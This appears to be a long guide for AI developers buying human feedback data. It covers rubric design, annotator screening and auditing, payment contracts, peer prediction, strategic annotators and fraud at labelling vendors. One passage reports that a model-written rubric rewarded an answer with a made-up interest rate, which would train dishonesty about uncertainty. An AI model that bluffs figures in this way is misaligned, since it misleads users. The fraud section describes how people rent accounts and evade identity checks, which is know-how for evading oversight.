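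Suppose the developer asks five annotators which answer is better overall, and four choose A because it is friendlier, more detailed and addresses the knees. The developer then has a pharmacist write a rubric.

| Criterion | Points | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that turmeric may increase the risk of bleeding with warfarin | 5 | No | Yes |
| Says that the evidence is limited | 4 | No | Yes |
| Tells the user to ask a clinic or pharmacist before starting | 4 | No | Yes |
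| Names a warning sign of bleeding | 2 | Yes | No |
| Suggests something else for the knees | 2 | Yes | No |
| **Total** | **17** | **4** | **13** |

The ranking changes for two reasons. Most of the annotators probably didn't know about the interaction, and the rubric gives every grader the pharmacist's knowledge. The annotators also decided for themselves how much friendliness and detail should count, but the rubric fixes the weights before anyone sees an answer. It gives no points for friendliness, which the developer may regret if the model becomes curt.

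The weights are still somebody's opinion, and if the last two criteria were worth 7 points each, A would win by 14 to 13. Adding up points also lets an answer make up for a serious omission. An answer that met every criterion except the first would score 12, only one point less than B, despite not mentioning that turmeric may cause bleeding. The developer can prevent this by giving zero to any answer that fails the first criterion.

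Graders need to apply such a rule strictly. In one *RubricBench* case, a model judge noted that an answer lacked the complete piece of code the rubric required, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

The annotators for *RubricBench* followed rules that a buyer could copy. They wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, each testing one thing. They worked from the prompt alone, since someone who has already seen an answer may write criteria to fit it. They also included requirements the user hadn't stated, such as rest stops on a walking tour for elderly people. Two annotators drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria that both supported.

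### Screening annotators

A pharmacy degree is good evidence that someone knows about drug interactions, but the vendor has to verify that the degree is real. It is weaker evidence that the person will follow a rubric they disagree with. Trial tasks test that more directly.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It selected them on four measures:

- how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive
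- how often they agreed with its researchers' rankings of answers
- how well they wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which OpenAI scored from 1 to 7
- which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

OpenAI used rough cutoffs of 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Applicants assessed themselves on the last measure. OpenAI wanted a team that understood a wide range of groups, but it could not legally hire people by demographic category.

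The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group, from the same vendors but unscreened, agreed 77.3% of the time. This is a reason to doubt that a selective vendor will supply more consistent judgments. The screening may still have worked, because people can agree on a wrong answer and OpenAI mainly wanted annotators who would notice sensitive content.

A developer should also measure how often its own researchers agree before it sets a cutoff. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed only about 73% of the time. If that is typical of the task, a 90% cutoff will reject nearly everyone, and many of those who pass will have done so by luck.

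The result of a short trial also depends heavily on luck. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 75%, an applicant who would agree with the researchers 80% of the time in the long run has about a 20% chance of failing. One who would agree only 65% of the time has about a 25% chance of passing. With 100 questions, those chances fall to about 9% and 2%.

Many vendors now interview applicants with an AI avatar before any trial. Bianet reports that these systems assess the technical depth of answers, pace, enunciation and filler words. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but a low acceptance rate partly reflects how many people apply. People with PhDs have complained on Reddit that they see no pattern in who gets through.

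There is no good public evidence that these interviews select better judges. Fluent speech seems a poor guide to how carefully someone reads, and scoring it may exclude good pharmacists working in a second language. A developer could ask the vendor to give the trial tasks to a random sample of rejected applicants. If they do as well as the accepted ones, the interview isn't helping to select better judges.

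### Rubrics by physicians and by models

HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example of experts writing rubrics on a large scale. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations on seven themes, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned each one points based on its importance. OpenAI counts 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation.

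At $83 each, the price in the earlier example, 5,000 rubrics would cost $415,000. A model could draft them for very little money, so several groups have tested whether its drafts are as good as human-written ones.

*RubricBench* had models choose the better of two answers for 1,147 prompts. The models judged with no rubric, then with a rubric they had written themselves, then with one written by people. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the human preference.

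| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

The models applied rubrics fairly well but wrote them poorly. On safety questions, Gemini 3 Flash was right less than 30% of the time with its own rubrics and about 90% of the time with human-written ones. For the savings question, the model-written rubric only checked the arithmetic, so the judge chose an answer that used a made-up interest rate of 3% over a request for the rate. Training a model on that rubric would make it less honest about uncertainty.

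The gap of 22 to 28 points is probably larger than a buyer would see on ordinary prompts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues deliberately kept hard pairs, including some where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Newer models may also write better rubrics.

In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had three newer models write rubrics for 105 HealthBench questions. They had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its own answer to each question to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric, then counted how many more of the physicians' criteria the answer met. With rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the edited answers met 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had failed. With rubrics by the other two models, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

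The reverse test gave a very different result. When Skalnes and colleagues had answers edited to fail the model-written rubrics, the answers stopped meeting 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had met before. Model-written rubrics therefore seem useful for detecting that answers have got worse, but much less useful as a target for improving them.

The gap may not be entirely due to the models. Editing answers to satisfy the physicians' rubrics did little to raise their scores on the model-written ones either. Any two authors may include the same basics but differ on the extras, and a strong model's answers already cover most of the basics. Comparing two physicians' rubrics for the same question would show how much of the gap comes from such differences between authors.

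Other studies also found that the drafts differ from experts' rubrics, but showed that they can be improved. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) found that rubrics from off-the-shelf models shared little wording with human ones and were only moderately similar in meaning. *RubricArmor* (2026) identifies two faults: leaving out an essential criterion and wording one too loosely. A rubric for the turmeric question might have no criterion about bleeding, or might require only that the answer "mentions safety", which answer A does.

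*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts several rubrics, picks the one that best separates good answers from bad, and then adds and removes criteria. Its scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% more closely than the best rival system's did. A small Qwen model trained on its rubrics also did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on a rival's. Both figures compare one system with another, so they do not show that either can replace physicians. Tkachenko and colleagues work for Handshake, a vendor.

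Even part of an expert rubric can improve a model's judgments. In *RubricBench*, Gemini 3 Flash was right about 58% of the time with its own complete rubric, 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from the full human rubric, and 85.3% with eight. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore pay experts to write only the two or three most important criteria for each of many questions, and let a model draft the rest.

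### Separating errors from differences in values

An annotator who believes turmeric is perfectly safe with warfarin is mistaken, and she may change her mind after reading the case reports. But two annotators who disagree about whether to comfort a grieving user with religious language may both understand the question, and no further fact will settle their disagreement.

A developer can often tell an error from a difference in values by showing both annotators the same evidence, asking for their reasons and repeating the question a few weeks later. Errors tend to disappear or change, while differences in values persist and follow a pattern. Some disagreements involve both facts and values. For example, whether a patient should accept a risk of bleeding for less pain depends on how large the risk is, a factual question, and on how much the pain matters to that patient.

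Two large studies show how much people differ on questions of value. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. The samples from Britain and the United States matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. In late 2023, participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. Many of the conversations were about controversial subjects.

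Participants mostly agreed that accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with widely spread ratings that averaged 54. Their rankings of the models also differed by where they lived. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied considerably.

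No model was the first choice of a majority. The most popular one among Americans had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice out of four. Those models are now old, but the result arose because people want different things from the same answer, which is probably still true.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. One set of answers contrasted secular with traditional values, and another contrasted personal freedom with economic and physical security. In every country, people's preferences centred on a balanced position, but many people leaned each way on both scales.

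When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom. They matched the preferences of only 41% of people. This is a problem for anyone buying comparisons, because annotators can only choose from the answers they see. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained no traditional answer, or none that emphasised security.

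The researchers found a simple remedy. They asked one model to write four answers that represented diverse values, and the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question.

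#### How a majority label erases a minority

Most datasets keep one label per comparison, which hides disagreement among annotators. Suppose ten annotators each judge the same 100 pairs of answers for grieving users, and each pair has one secular and one religious answer. Seven annotators always prefer the secular answer and three always prefer the religious one. If the developer keeps the majority's choice, it gets 100 labels for the secular answer and none for the religious one, as if all ten had agreed.

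Keeping all 1,000 votes is of limited help, because they split 700 to 300, the same as in the earlier example where 30% of labels were random mistakes. The reward model therefore can't distinguish a minority view from errors, and training pushes the language model towards the secular answer for everyone.

If the developer records who cast each vote, it can tell random mistakes from consistent differences between annotators. If the votes for the religious answer had been random mistakes, each of the ten annotators would have chosen it about 30 times. Instead, three chose it every time and the other seven never did. The developer could then train the model to ask users what they would find comforting, or to follow cues in what they write.

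Majority voting is still a good way to remove scattered errors, and a developer should use it for questions such as whether an answer gives the right dose.

### Whose judgment the model should follow

A vendor can recruit physicians, patients or a sample of the Brazilian public, but the developer has to decide whose judgments the model should follow. If it doesn't, it will get the values of whoever the vendor has available. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a survey, about 75% were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Selecting annotators who agree with the developer's researchers also selects for the researchers' values.

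The case for a panel of experts is strongest when a question has a correct answer that most people don't know. A representative sample of the public would probably have preferred answer A, with its bad advice about turmeric. But medical expertise does not make a physician an authority on how much risk someone else should accept, or on whether an answer should mention God.

For questions like those, a representative sample is a better choice, because it gives the people affected by the model's answers a say in them. Kirk and colleagues found that choosing a model from the ratings of a single group, such as men, tended to leave people outside that group worse off. In one test, the model chosen by 100 white Americans suited the population better on average than the one chosen by a representative sample of 100 Americans, but it suited non-white people worse. A good average can hide a loss to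 a minority, so the developer needs to look at results for each group.

Sampling has limits too. The developer has to decide which population to represent, and a national sample may be very different from the people who use its product. People also sometimes prefer things that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues mention users who want a model to seem human despite evidence that this can be harmful.

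A developer's written principles can rule such things out whatever annotators prefer. Outsiders can also read and criticise a published principle, whereas a choice buried in 100,000 comparisons is very hard to find. The obvious objection is that a company with a product to sell is writing the rules. But some decisions have to come from the developer, including which goals annotators should put first. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to prioritise helpfulness when they labelled the training data, but truth and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

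It seems best to divide the work by the kind of judgment needed, even within a single rubric. For the turmeric question, pharmacists should write the criteria about bleeding and evidence. People who take warfarin could decide how many points an answer should get for helping with the pain. The developer has to decide whether the model should explain how to take the capsules when a user has read the warning and still wants them. It should put that decision in the instructions before judging starts.

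## Checking the work and paying for care

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two answers from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset to show why preference comparisons are hard to check. Both answers to "What is the history of the bed?" begin with simple platforms, go on to mattresses and canopies, and end with adjustable beds. A careful annotator could prefer either one, so the choice doesn't show whether the annotator read them. If many comparisons have no correct answer, a surprising label is weak evidence of carelessness.

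The developer can't tell from the trained model who was careless either. Suppose 40 annotators each judge 300 of the 12,000 items in the earlier $1 million order. Training a reward model without one person's labels would remove only 2.5% of the data, and any improvement could come from the change of data subset rather than that person's carelessness. In the Skywork experiments described earlier, the choice of subset alone changed scores by up to 0.6 points. Developers also mix labels from many people with labels from AI models, which makes one person's effect even harder to isolate.

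### Four ways to check an annotator

In an expert audit, a senior annotator or one of the developer's researchers judges a random sample of the annotator's items and counts how often the two judgments match. Reading the items can also show the cause of a mistake, such as a misunderstood instruction. But the expert has preferences too. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes InstructGPT's annotators as an extension of OpenAI's researchers, who wanted people to judge as they would. On that project, disagreeing with a researcher was an error. If a developer wants annotators' own opinions, the same disagreement may be what it is paying for.

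The developer mixes golden questions, which have known answers, into ordinary work, but someone first has to find questions whose answers are certain. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a substitute that needs no answer key. Two models, one known to be stronger, answer each prompt, and the developer records how often a person prefers the stronger model's answer. The stronger model will sometimes write the worse answer, so the developer needs many prompts to judge a person.

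The developer can also give the same items to several annotators and compare their choices. This requires no expert, but annotators who make the same mistake will still agree. In the turmeric example, four of the five annotators chose the answer that gave dangerous advice.

Finally, the developer can show an annotator some items twice and check whether the two choices match. Legitimate differences between people don't affect this test of self-consistency.

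### How many items a check needs

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare the audit with the repeated items using a simple model. An annotator takes care on a share q of items and picks at random on the rest. The chance that the annotator agrees with an expert on an audited item is

(1 + cq) / 2

c measures how clear and widely shared the preferences are. For each item, let p be the chance that a careful person prefers the first answer and p_e the chance that the expert does. Then c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½). If everyone agrees on every item, c is 1. If careful people and experts both split 77 to 23 in favor of the same answer on every item, c is about 0.3. If every item is a toss-up, c is 0 and the audit cannot measure care.

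For a repeated item, the chance that the annotator's two choices match is

(1 + (1 − d)q) / 2

where d measures honest inconsistency. A careful person gives different answers on a share d/2 of repeated items, so d = 0.2 means one contradiction in ten.

Suppose a developer wants to distinguish an annotator who takes care on 80% of items from one who always does. It accepts a 5% chance of passing the less careful annotator and a 5% chance of failing the careful one. If p₀ and p₁ are their chances of agreeing on an item, the number of items required is roughly

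n = [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

With c = 0.3, the two annotators agree with the expert 62% and 65% of the time, and it takes about 2,800 items to detect that 3-point difference reliably. With d = 0.2, they agree with themselves 82% and 90% of the time, and about 200 items are enough.

| Check | Agreement if q = 0.8 | Agreement if q = 1 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
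| Expert audit, c = 0.3 | 62% | 65% | 2,800 |
| Expert audit, c = 0.45 | 68% | 72.5% | 1,100 |
| Repeated items, d = 0.2 | 82% | 90% | 200 |
| Golden questions, c = 0.95 | 88% | 97.5% | 70 |

The second row matches InstructGPT's screened annotators, assuming they were always careful. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The last row treats a golden question as an audited item on which nearly everyone agrees.

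Having an expert audit 2,800 items would cost $14,000 per annotator, even at $5 an item. It would also take almost three weeks of output from someone who judges 1,000 items a week. A developer that could afford this might as well have the expert label the data, though it would then need a way to check the expert's labels.

Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how large an audit must be for four preference datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback needed 100 to 500 items per annotator to reduce the combined error rate to a reasonable level. Skywork needed far fewer because most of its preferences were clear.

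Those figures are best cases because they assume that the auditor knows exactly what share of careful people would prefer each answer. The researchers estimated these shares from existing preference data and models, but a real auditor usually has only one expert's verdict. In the example with c = 0.3, comparing the annotator with the known majority choice instead of a single expert would reduce the requirement from 2,800 items to about 680. That is a reason to compare annotators with a panel, but the panel has to be large enough to establish the majority on every item, and the developer has to pay for all of its labels.

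### Consistent but careless

Repeated items don't catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer. This annotator would match on all 200 repeats, while a careful person with d = 0.2 would match on about 180. The model doesn't account for this because it treats carelessness as a coin flip, whereas a person in a hurry is more likely to use a shortcut.

Some shortcuts are easy to catch. If the developer shows the same pair of answers twice and swaps their order, an annotator who always picks the first one will contradict themselves every time. Swapping doesn't catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer. An expert audit would catch that annotator only slowly if the expert also tends to prefer longer answers. If the expert picks the longer answer 60% of the time, the annotator will agree with the expert 60% of the time. When c = 0.3, that is only 5 points below a careful annotator's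 agreement rate, and it takes about 1,000 audited items to tell the two apart.

Golden questions are much better than repeated items at catching someone who always picks the longer answer, provided that the shorter answer is correct in half of them. That person would get about 15 out of 30 right, while a careful person would get nearly all of them right. A developer should therefore use both, and should never pay for self-consistency alone.

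The repeated-item test also depends on an assumed value of d. Liu, Wang and colleagues set d at 0.02 in their main simulations and tried values up to 0.2, but they did not measure it by having annotators judge items twice. For questions of value, d may be much higher. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer such questions without a settled opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the wording. If careful people contradict themselves on a quarter of items, d is 0.5 and the test needs about 860 repeats instead of 200.

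In two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They read this as evidence that developers are training on noise. The removed annotators might also have found the questions harder or held less common views, so developers should check whose labels they are dropping before treating the filtered data as better.

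A developer can estimate d by having its own researchers judge the same items twice, several days apart, under good conditions. After only an hour, an annotator can remember a guess and repeat it, which makes guessing look like careful judgment.

The cost is manageable when the developer spreads it over more items. At $5 an item, 200 repeats cost $1,000, which adds 20% to the bill for a week of 1,000 items but only 5% for a month of 4,000. Small expert audits are still useful. An expert who reads 20 items can't estimate q precisely, but may notice that the annotator has been rewarding vague answers because an instruction was unclear.

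### Choosing golden questions

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) set two requirements for golden questions. The correct answer should be nearly certain, because a wrong choice when the options are close is weak evidence of carelessness. The questions should also look like ordinary items, since annotators who can spot a test will be careful only on the test.

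They find such questions by keeping the items on which a reward model is most confident about what people will choose. They tried this on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model's prediction matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of items where it was most confident. They suggest having experts then filter the list, and using between a few tens and about a hundred questions. Annotators who compare notes could soon recognise the repeated questions in a much smaller set.

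They then tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person judged which of two responses was safer for nine prompts, two of which were golden questions. The other seven also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy on them. Half the participants got golden questions that looked like the rest. The other half got the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both golden questions right.

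| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Tells the reader which response to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who failed either kind of golden question did worse on the other seven questions, and the gap was larger for the disguised kind. The disguised kind's 4-point advantage is uncertain, because each half had only 45 people and one extra mistake lowered a person's accuracy by 14 points. The trial also doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because it had no group without a bonus. People who failed still got more than 80% of the ordinary questions right, so dismissing someone over a single missed golden question would be harsh.

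The larger weakness is that golden questions are easy by design. If one answer tells a warfarin patient to double the dose, someone who skims will still choose correctly. The same person may then guess on the turmeric question, where choosing well requires looking up the evidence. In the model, q is the same for every item, but care may well fall as items get longer and harder. Experts could write harder golden questions and check the answers, but this would cost more. A language model can also answer the easy ones, so passing them doesn't prove that a person did the work.

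### Paying for measured care

Reading carefully takes effort from the annotator, but a wrong label mostly harms the developer, who can't see how carefully anyone read. Economists call this moral hazard. The usual remedy is to make pay depend on something that the developer can measure and that improves with effort.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two ways of paying for careful work. A bonus contract pays a fixed extra amount to anyone who passes a test. A linear contract pays in proportion to the measured result. For example, a developer using 200 repeated items with d = 0.2 could pay a $200 bonus for at least 173 matches, or $2.50 for every match above the 100 that guessing would produce.

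| Share of items judged with care | Expected matches | Expected linear pay | Chance of earning the bonus | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 140 | $100 | Almost 0% | $0 |
| 80% | 164 | $160 | 6% | $11 |
| 90% | 172 | $180 | 47% | $94 |
| 95% | 176 | $190 | 78% | $156 |
| 100% | 180 | $200 | 96% | $191 |

An annotator who improves from 50% to 80% earns $60 more under the linear contract but $11 more under the bonus. Improving from 90% to 100% adds $20 under the linear contract and $97 under the bonus. The bonus is therefore a strong incentive near the pass mark and a very weak one far below it. A developer could strengthen the linear incentive by raising the rate and lowering the base pay.

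The bonus also exposes careful people to more bad luck. Someone who is careful on every item will still lose the whole $200 about one time in 23. Under the linear contract, that person's pay typically varies by about $11 because of luck, or by about $53 if the rate is five times as high, to match the incentive the bonus gives near the pass mark.

Most of the theory follows from that risk. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that annotators dislike uncertain pay, so the developer has to pay them extra to accept it. They compare each contract with what the developer would gain if it could see q directly and pay for it. With n checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best bonus contract and 1/n under the best linear one. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its original size under a bonus and to 25% under linear pay. They prove that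 no contract can improve on the 1/n rate.

The bonus does worse because annotators respond to it strategically. If their care stayed fixed above the pass mark, the chance of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially as the developer checked more items. But a more precise test also lets annotators ease off to just above the mark, so some risk of failing remains. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that the same slow rate applies to many other measurements, including quality scores for answers that annotators write themselves.

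These rates describe how fast the shortfall shrinks, not how large it is. In one simulation, the shortfall under linear pay with n checks was about 0.0123/n on a scale where the ideal was worth about 0.30, so 100 checks would leave the developer about 0.04% short. That simulation assumed very consistent annotators and particular costs of effort, but it suggests that a good linear contract soon gets close to the ideal when the measure is sound. Neither contract can make up for a poor measure, and both would give full pay to the annotator who always picks the longer answer.

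Developers also don't know how much effort careful annotation takes or how annotators will respond to a given offer. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest trying a small set of contracts over several rounds and shifting towards the ones that work best. If a vendor pays the annotators, the extra money can only have an effect if the vendor passes it on to them.

#### When a model labels first

Paying annotators to be careful is harder when they only review labels suggested by a model. If the model is nearly always right, an annotator can approve everything and look accurate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that as the model's error rate falls, the payment needed to prevent this rises in inverse proportion.

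Suppose checking an item takes effort worth $1 to an annotator who is paid only for the errors they find. If the model is wrong on 2% of items, the reward for each error has to be at least $50 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.5%, it has to be at least $200. Planting wrong suggestions in 10% of the items would reduce the necessary reward to about $10, but the developer would pay it more often and would have to remove the planted errors before training.

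### Paying for honest answers without an answer key

Buyers can't use golden questions to reward an honest opinion about how gently to break bad news, because no one can write an answer key. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for questions without one, based on the idea that an honest and informative answer helps predict what other people will say.

The simplest scheme pays two annotators whenever they agree, but this can reward them for guessing the popular answer. A pharmacist who knows that most annotators like the friendly answer about turmeric would earn more by choosing it too.

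A better version uses each annotator's report to predict a colleague's. Suppose past data show that a randomly chosen colleague prefers answer A 70% of the time when the annotator prefers A, but only 40% of the time when the annotator prefers B. The scheme then treats a report of A as predicting a 70% chance that the colleague will say A, and a report of B as predicting a 40% chance. It pays the annotator, in dollars, 1 minus the square of the prediction's error.

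| Report | Colleague says A | Colleague says B |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.91 | $0.51 |
| B | $0.64 | $0.84 |

If their colleagues are honest, workers expect to earn more by telling the truth. Someone who prefers A expects to earn 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = $0.79 by saying so, compared with $0.70 for claiming to prefer B. Someone who prefers B expects $0.76 for the truth and $0.67 for a lie.

But everyone could also agree to say A every time. Each person would then earn $0.91 without reading anything, which is more than an honest annotator can expect. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that giving the same answer every time is a stable outcome, and proposes penalties when everyone does it.

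Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, adapt the idea to comparisons. Their rule combines a bonus for matching one colleague's report with a penalty for matching another's, so a group that always gives the same report gains nothing overall. The rule assumes that people who tend to prefer A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C at least as strongly. Under that assumption, honesty is stable and pays more than any other stable outcome in which everyone follows the same strategy. Each person need judge only one pair of answers, but the pairs must overlap, so the developer needs at least three answers to a prompt.

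Even this guarantee assumes that annotators have nothing to coordinate on except their honest preferences, but they can all see which answer is longer. If everyone always picks the longer one, their reports will be consistent and match perfectly, so the rule will pay them very well. Neither self-consistency checks nor peer prediction can detect this shortcut, so a developer using either still needs some questions with known answers.

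Rawat lists Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, among the older ways to pay for subjective reports that nobody can immediately verify. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method pays for accurate predictions and for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 20% of annotators prefer the cautious answer about turmeric, while the typical prediction was 10%. That answer scores ln(20/10), or about 0.69, and the popular one scores ln(80/90), or about −0.12. The reasoning is that people who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so an honest minority can earn more than the majority.

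Annotators can also exploit this method by colluding. If a fifth of them agree to choose B when the rest expect only 5% to choose it, B looks surprisingly common and the method rewards them as if they knew something the others didn't. The method also needs many people per item and an extra answer from each, which makes it expensive for routine labelling.

Peer prediction may also fail to encourage honesty when annotators earn a bonus for reaching a set score. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual guarantee is that honesty gives the highest average score, which is enough only if an annotator's benefit rises linearly with the score. Someone who needs 80 points for a bonus may do better with a strategy that lowers their average score but makes reaching 80 more likely. They propose a stronger standard, under which honesty gives the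 best chance of reaching any given score, and a scoring rule that meets it for questions with two possible answers.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) meet a similar standard for rankings in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. In their method, an annotator's pay depends on how many pairs of answers they put in the same order as one other annotator, chosen at random. They tested the method on simulated data and on people's rankings of sushi, so its effect on paid annotators is still unknown.

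A scoring rule that encourages honesty can still measure an individual's work poorly. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) argues for judging these rules on both counts. A careful annotator will score badly if the randomly chosen colleague they are compared with is careless. Over hundreds of items with different colleagues, this should mostly average out, but over 20 it may not.

### Annotators who want to steer the model

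Some annotators may read carefully but misreport what they think to make the model adopt their views. They will pass golden questions on other subjects and can answer consistently when an item is repeated, so the usual checks won't catch them. Public evidence of how often paid annotators do this is hard to find, though the motive is obvious on subjects such as religion and politics.

Suppose ten annotators rate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much religious language a model should use with grieving people. Seven want 20 and three want 60. If the developer trains the model towards the average and everyone answers honestly, the target is 32. If the three who want 60 report 100 instead, the target rises to 44, which is closer to what they want.

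A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. In this example, the developer could use the median, which stays at 20 however much the three exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this standard to RLHF and defines a weaker version in which annotators can gain only a limited amount by misreporting.

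A method that protects against exaggeration can also ignore sincere strong preferences. Rawat describes this as a trade-off between honest reporting and the quality of the final model. If each person's dissatisfaction in the example is the square of the distance between the model and what they want, the total is 3,360 for the honest average of 32 and 4,800 for the median, or 43% more.

| What happens | Setting used | Total dissatisfaction |
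|---|---|---|
| Average, everyone honest | 32 | 3,360 |
| Average, one of the three exaggerates | 36 | 3,520 |
| Average, all three exaggerate | 44 | 4,800 |
| Median, with or without exaggeration | 20 | 4,800 |

Even if all three exaggerate, the median does exactly as much damage here as the manipulation it prevents. If only one exaggerates, the average is clearly better. The median would be better with other numbers, for example if one person could report 1,000, but limiting how far any single report can move the result would handle that case with less damage.

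Preference comparisons already have such a limit, since each label is only one vote. But an annotator who prefers the religious answer only 70% of the time can still exaggerate by choosing it every time. Hao and Duan studied this kind of misreporting in 2024 and proposed that the developer learn over repeated rounds which annotators are most accurate. That works for questions whose answers the developer can eventually check, but less well for questions of value.

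A simpler precaution is to assign items at random and cap each person's share of the labels on a sensitive subject. If 100 annotators each judge 1% of the comparisons about religion, an annotator who always lies can change at most 1% of the labels. A coordinated group could change more, so the developer should also record who gave each label.

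## Establishing where the feedback came from

Recording who gave each label only helps if the record is true. Suppose a vendor delivers a rubric about turmeric and warfarin and attributes it to a licensed pharmacist. The pharmacist may be real and licensed, yet have rented her account to someone else or had ChatGPT draft the criteria. The buyer therefore needs separate evidence that she is a licensed pharmacist, that she was the person using the account, and that she wrote the criteria herself.

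| Claim | Evidence for it | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person did the work | Typing and timing records, live calls | A person who submits a model's answer |
| The person had the stated identity and qualification | Identity documents, the licence register, repeat checks during the project | Someone else using the account between checks |
| No model made the judgment for them | Logs of copying and pasting, screen monitoring, saved drafts | A chatbot on a second device |
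| They agreed to this use | A signed contract that names the use | A worker who is not the person who signed |
| Nobody altered the record | A digital signature, a log of edits | An entry that was false from the start |
| The vendor did not also sell it to a rival | An exclusivity clause, an audit of the vendor's sales | A copy that someone took without recording it |

Few purchases need all of these checks. A developer buying a shared dataset doesn't need exclusivity, and one that wants the public's opinion doesn't need to verify raters' professional licences.

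### Identity and qualifications

Much of the public evidence of fraud concerns people who misrepresented their identity or qualifications. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises internal Scale AI documents obtained by Inc. magazine. Scale's Bulba Experts programme was supposed to have specialists train Google's models. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and text from GPT models. A former manager said that clients asked for people with particular degrees, but nobody checked the contributors' credentials. Some of the spammers Scale caught disguised their location to get back in.

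Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything went to customers. The documents do describe some screening, advising supervisors to run submissions through an AI-text detector, but they don't show how much bad work reached Google.

Checking identity at sign-up would have kept out some of these people, but it can't show who uses the account afterwards. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts at Outlier, a platform that Scale owns. A reporter posing as a Spanish resident met a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an account in the resident's name. The man connected through a residential proxy, a service that made his traffic seem to come from a Spanish home. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification.

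In a second test, a reporter offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. Six people from Kenya replied. One showed an account from Canada that he said he had used the week before, in return for half the pay. Outlier said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also looks for suspicious behaviour. It seems to catch some of this, because another of the six complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts. The sellers' claims are weak evidence of the market's size, and one seller took $100 from the reporters and delivered nothing.

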